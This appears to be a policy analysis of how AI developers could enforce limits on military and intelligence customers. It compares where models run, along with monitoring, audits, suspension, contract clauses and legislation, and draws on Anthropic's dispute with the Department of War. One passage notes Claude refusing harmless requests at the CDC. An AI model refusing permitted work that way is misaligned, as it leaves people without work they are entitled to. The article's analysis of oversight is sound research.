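Anthropic can't currently supply Claude for the department's contracts, either directly or as a subcontractor. Defence contractors can still use Claude for their commercial work and for other agencies. While defending the § 3252 designation, the Justice Department said it would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. That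 assurance concerned the designation Lin has since struck down, so a cautious contractor might not rely on it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, was starting to use it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might poison its own models. The government may simply have wanted Mythos, which had no obvious OpenAI equivalent at the time, badly enough to overlook the designation.

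For most other classified work, the department did find a substitute. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic and expected to finish by the end of the month. Anthropic never gave up its bans, just as Lundbeck never sold to death chambers again. But the bans no longer restrain the department, which now does the work with models whose makers accepted broader terms. The switch took about six months, far less time than Ohio or Indiana spent looking for execution drugs.

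The cost to Anthropic is harder to measure. Before Lin's first order, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. That estimate assumed that the designations and the wider bans would all take effect, but Lin's orders have blocked the wider bans since March.

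The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the meantime. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came while her order was protecting the company. Anthropic has evidently survived losing the Pentagon as a customer, but nobody knows how it would have fared if every defence contractor had also been required to stop dealing with it.

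## Which enforcement methods could work for frontier AI models?

The company could not detect whether the Department of War was breaking either of Anthropic's two bans, because Claude Gov ran where Anthropic could not monitor or stop it. OpenAI says it has kept far more control over the models it supplies to the same department for equally secret work. Most of the difference comes from where each model runs.

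### Four ways for a government to run a model

An agency can send its prompts to the developer's own servers, as an ordinary business does. It can run the model in a government cloud, in data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft reserves for government customers. It can run the model on a classified network with no link to the internet. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy, and run it on its own machines.

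| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Prompts and answers, unless the contract forbids reading them | The model and its filters, at any time | Any account, at once |
| Government cloud | Whatever the contract allows | Filters and model versions, if the customer agrees | The service, if the developer still runs it |
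| Isolated classified network | Nothing | Only the next version it delivers | Only future deliveries |
| Open weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A customer doesn't belong in the third row just because its work is secret. OpenAI's classified deployment stays in the cloud, and *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out installing the models on "edge devices", computers that work away from a data centre, such as those inside a drone. This is OpenAI's own account from the first days of the deal, so it is better evidence of what the company planned than of what happened.

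A developer that has the technical means to enforce a limit can still sign away the right to use them. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a statement in which Google described its classified deal as API access, which normally means the customer sends requests to a model and never holds a copy. But Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has "full discretion" over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) draws the same contrast.

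The US government has since tried to settle the matter for every supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, restricts vendors' power to interfere with AI that troops depend on, but it is unclear which kinds of interference the government can approve. On one reading, approval excuses only modifications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that prior approval would also excuse disabling and degrading the AI. On that reading, OpenAI may keep a filter that the department has accepted but may not tighten it without prior approval. OpenAI's arrangement predates the memo, and it is unclear whether the memo has changed it.

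### Ten methods in four settings

The table gives a rough judgment of where each method could work.

| Method | Developer's servers | Government cloud | Isolated network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and tiered access | Yes | Yes | Before delivery | No |
| Approval of named uses | Yes | Yes | On paper | No |
| Limits trained into the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until someone removes them |
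| Automated monitoring | Yes | If the contract allows | By the customer only | By the customer only |
| Review of usage records | Yes | If the contract allows | On site only | On site only |
| Cleared company staff | Little need | Yes | Yes | By invitation |
| Independent auditors | Yes | Yes | With clearances | If a law requires it |
| Graduated suspension | Yes | If the contract allows | New versions only | No |
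| Expiring licences | Yes | Yes | Mostly on paper | No |
| Common terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | If those developers join |

### Choosing the customer and the task

A developer already knows the identity of a government customer such as the Pentagon, so screening means finding out which office will use the model and what for. Developers can combine this with tiered access, which reserves the most dangerous capabilities for fewer customers.

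Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case. Nolan (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the company worried that the model's hacking skills could make large cyberattacks more likely. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

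Like Lundbeck's programme, Glasswing controls who gets the product. It does much less to control what approved users do with it, which is the usual difficulty when the customer is an intelligence agency. The seller's home government can also still change the list of customers, as Washington did with Planet's. After the June order that made Anthropic suspend two models, the company restored one of them, Mythos 5, to "a set of US organizations" once the government approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The method may not last. Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

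A narrower method is to approve only named uses. The customer lists its purposes, the developer agrees to them, and any other use needs a new agreement. Anthropic plans something like this in its Cyber Verification Program, which would give more organisations access to Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. A developer can also turn down a single project. Tom's Hardware reported that Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google still signed its classified deal two months later.

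The approval has to come before the work starts. Otherwise, the developer would have a say over live operations, which Emil Michael objected to. Named uses of a general-purpose model are also hard to separate. Scientific American noted that because Claude was working on a classified network, inside software made by the defence contractor Palantir, Anthropic staff might be unable to tell where analysis ended and targeting began.

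### Building the limit in

Limits trained into a model are the only technical safeguard that still works on an isolated network. They work less well when the weights are open, because a government with modest expertise can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Refusals are limited by what the user shows the model. A model may well refuse to profile every protester in a city, but a request to tidy a table of addresses doesn't show where the table came from. Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The developer and customer can make refusals easier to predict by jointly testing them before deployment and writing down the results.

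Some developers are also training models to behave more predictably when a limit applies. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as THE Journal described it in September 2026, would require the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A military customer would probably welcome the shutdown requirement if its own officers gave the order.

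### Watching how the customer uses it

Developers already monitor ordinary customers with classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. OpenAI says running its own classifiers lets it "independently verify" that the department stays within the company's limits. But intelligence analysts routinely write about weapons and surveillance, so a classifier tuned for the public would raise constant false alarms, and someone with a security clearance would have to review them.

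Deciding who should receive the alerts is harder. Claude Gov gave every prompt a risk score that Anthropic never saw, so the department already had a monitoring system but no outside reader. If the developer can't have the scores, they could go to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from the people it investigates. That would keep operational secrets inside the government and still let someone other than the user review the evidence.

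Reviewing usage records is less intrusive than reading the text itself, because the records show only which account used the model, when, how much data it sent and which other programs the model called. Microsoft's investigation of Unit 8200 relied on similar records. An agency that suddenly processes millions of short, similar inputs at night might be profiling the population or translating captured documents. The usage records wouldn't prove either, but they would give the developer a reason to ask and the customer a chance to explain. GSA's new clause may restrict even this kind of review in American civilian agencies.

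Company staff with security clearances could tell the two apart. OpenAI promises to send engineers to help the government and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but it doesn't say whether they can halt a task or only advise. Such staff also depend on the customer to show them its work, and their clearances may stop them from telling headquarters what they saw. This may have happened at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. They would be more useful if the contract named an official they could report suspected breaches to.

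Independent auditors need the same access but don't need to keep the customer happy. The nearest precedent for auditing an isolated network is in Italy, where members of a parliamentary committee searched a spyware log that the agencies could not erase. An AI developer could build a similar log into its product and make delivery conditional on inspections. The Italian case also shows the limit of the method, since the members learned only about what they searched for, which was one journalist in one log. NSO's reviews hardly count as audits, because the customer had to consent to each one.

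### Responding to a breach

Ending a whole contract is so drastic that a seller may never do it. Under graduated suspension, the developer first asks for an explanation, then blocks one office or feature, and ends the contract only if the abuse continues. Microsoft did roughly this when it disabled some services for one Israeli unit and kept the rest of the ministry as a customer. On an isolated network, a developer can only withhold the next version.

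The threat of withholding new models is stronger for AI than the equivalent was for encryption, where an old cipher stays secure for decades. Michael says the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A military that wants the best model therefore needs its supplier to keep providing new ones. But the old models keep working, and they are good enough for many abuses.

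A developer can decline to renew an expiring licence without breaking a promise. If the contract runs for a year, the developer can look at the customer's record before deciding whether to renew, and the customer has known the end date from the start. If the model runs on the developer's servers, access ends with the contract. On an isolated network, the developer could build in a date after which the model stops working, but the June memo seems to forbid that unless the government approves it. Otherwise the developer depends on the agency to delete its copy, as Maxar depends on customers to certify that they have deleted its pictures.

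Common terms across developers would strengthen all of these methods, as shared screening does for gene-synthesis companies. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and that the department planned a working group with the leading developers and cloud providers. Google's reported terms, two months later, were looser. Competitors that agree to refuse certain sales also risk violating antitrust law. Common terms are therefore safest when a government sets or approves them, which is little help when that government is the customer the terms are meant to restrain.

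### One clause in four settings

Suppose an agency agrees in a contract that it "will not use the model for mass surveillance of citizens". A military intelligence office buys location records for two million phones from a data broker. It finds the 6,000 phones that were at any of three protests, works out where their owners live, and has the model write a profile of each owner.

The office's lawyers could dispute that this was mass surveillance, although most people would call it that. They could argue that the office bought the data instead of collecting it, that it profiled 6,000 people and not the whole population, and that the citizens among them were incidental because it was looking for foreign agents. They could also point out that some of the 6,000 weren't citizens.

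OpenAI's amended wording would defeat some of those arguments. It protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which in American surveillance law includes permanent residents, and it expressly covers purchased data. But it forbids only "deliberate" tracking, so an agency could still make the argument about foreign agents. An earlier sentence in the same contract bars "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, and an agency could say that any internal rule at all was a constraint. OpenAI's clearest limit restricts who may use the service and, like Sandvine's rule about democracies, is easy to check. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

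OpenAI also says that a change in the law can't loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. If so, the department could not loosen the limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its own policy. The published extracts support this only in part. They give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but only in a sentence about testing. The ban itself applies where "Department policy requires human control", with no date, and the surveillance language refers to "applicable laws".

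How much any wording matters depends on whether someone can find the breach.

| Where the model runs | Evidence of the protest profiles | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Prompts, answers, filter alerts, a jump in volume | The developer, the same day |
| Government cloud | Volume and billing records, plus alerts if the contract shares them | The developer or cloud company, if the contract allows |
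| Isolated network | Logs on the agency's own system | Inspectors and legislators, or the developer when a new version is due |
| Open weights | Whatever logs the agency chose to keep | Courts and legislators, probably after a leak |

If the model ran on the developer's servers, 6,000 nearly identical requests would stand out even if nobody read them. But a careful office could match the data with ordinary database software and use the model only to write up the results in small batches. If the model ran in a government cloud, the same pattern of requests would show up in the billing, but a developer without a veto over lawful operations, such as Google, could do little about it because the office would insist that buying the data was lawful.

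If the model ran on an isolated network, the developer would learn of the profiles only from an insider and couldn't confirm the account. If the weights were open, the developer would have only a licence to rely on, much like Hacktivismo's. The protesters might then be the only people with a useful claim, if they found out about the profiles. Trump's memo bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it wouldn't give them a claim because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It also doesn't restrict lawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

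A clause with a numerical limit would be easier to enforce than one based on intent, which an agency can always deny. The clause might forbid the agency to profile more than 500 people in the country in any month without a court order, whatever the source of the data. The system would log every profile, and an outside inspector would read the log each quarter. The limit is arbitrary, and an agency could stay just under it, but the inspector could check compliance by counting profiles.

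### What if the model stops during an operation?

The White House justifies its rule against vendor shut-offs on the grounds that troops depend on these systems, and this is the best objection to most of the methods above. A seller that can shut off a system may do so at the wrong moment, for the wrong reason, or because another government told it to. Ukraine's experience with Maxar and Starlink gives military commanders reason to be cautious.

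The developer could give up the power to stop a running model and keep only the power to refuse new versions and new projects. Alternatively, a contract could require the developer to give notice, continuing service for 90 days after it objects, and longer if an operation is under way. Notice also gives a guilty customer time to prepare, as the first press reports did for Unit 8200, so the period should depend on the use. Soldiers may die if a model that supports them in combat stops without warning, while a model used to profile protesters can be stopped the same day without endangering anyone's life.

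Both sides can also agree on the limits in advance and test them, so that an officer learns of a refusal in an exercise rather than in battle. The memo appears to leave room for this, because its objections concern what companies might do without approval. It also leaves room for some continued dependence on suppliers that break its rules. Agencies are supposed to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year for important missions.

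Having several suppliers would reduce the danger further, because one company's withdrawal is only an inconvenience if a second model is ready. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind. Having a second model ready weakens the argument that no vendor may keep any conditions, but it also makes those conditions less effective, since a department that can switch models quickly has little reason to give way.

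### What if the government uses another model?

Claude's replacement shows how quickly that can happen. Michael, who was not a neutral source, told reporters that all the work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system, had moved to other models "months ago", and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". The memo encourages more switching by telling agencies to bring in models from many vendors and allowing them to adapt open-source models or build their own.

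A developer that refuses can still put a government at a disadvantage. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). One US official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the government platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weaker evidence about Claude itself than it seems.

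Losing access to one vendor's model hinders a government most in tasks that need the very best model, such as finding unknown flaws in software, where a few months' delay may matter a good deal. It makes almost no difference for the protest profiles, which many models could write. A single vendor is therefore especially badly placed to prevent domestic surveillance. A limit that covers every model, including one the government runs itself, has to come from a source other than a single vendor.

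### Limits set by legislatures

A statute would also answer the objection that private companies should not overrule elected governments. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who wrote the other half of Horowitz's article, argues that the authority to set these limits belongs to Congress. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by ASIS International, thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already passed laws on weapons and surveillance.

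Several senators tried in 2026 to restrict military use of AI by law. In March, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, announced a bill to stop the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans, launch nuclear weapons, or kill with autonomous weapons that no human has authorised. The bill is softer than the announcement. As Responsible Statecraft describes it, the bill requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" for autonomous weapons, and forbids spying on people in the United States only when there is no legal reason for it. González, a critic quoted there, called it misleading to say that such proposals would "prohibit" military uses of AI.

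Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office announced a stricter bill in June (*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). It would ban mass domestic surveillance, the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons, and the use of AI to target as well as launch nuclear weapons. MeriTalk reported that senior officials would have to approve certain "high-consequence actions", which means the government itself would approve named uses. Another bill that MeriTalk describes would extend its limits to the help the military gives other federal agencies. Without that provision, a police agency could ask the army to run the protest profiles. The bill would also give whistleblowers confidential and anonymous ways to report misuse.

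The version with the best prospects is weaker on surveillance. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules on military AI that the Republican majority had accepted. The bill would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would require autonomous weapons to allow human intervention and to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. But the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. Liang thought it uncertain whether the rules would pass the full Congress.

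Even under a strong statute, the evidence would remain in classified logs. Congress has a stronger right to see them than any developer does, but it may not get a prompt answer, as Senator Gary Peters found when he asked about ICE's spyware contract. Horowitz adds that a system that relies on holding commanders accountable works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that this White House does. The Senate bill's record-keeping requirements may therefore prove more useful than its bans, because a later Congress, a court or an inspector could still use the records.
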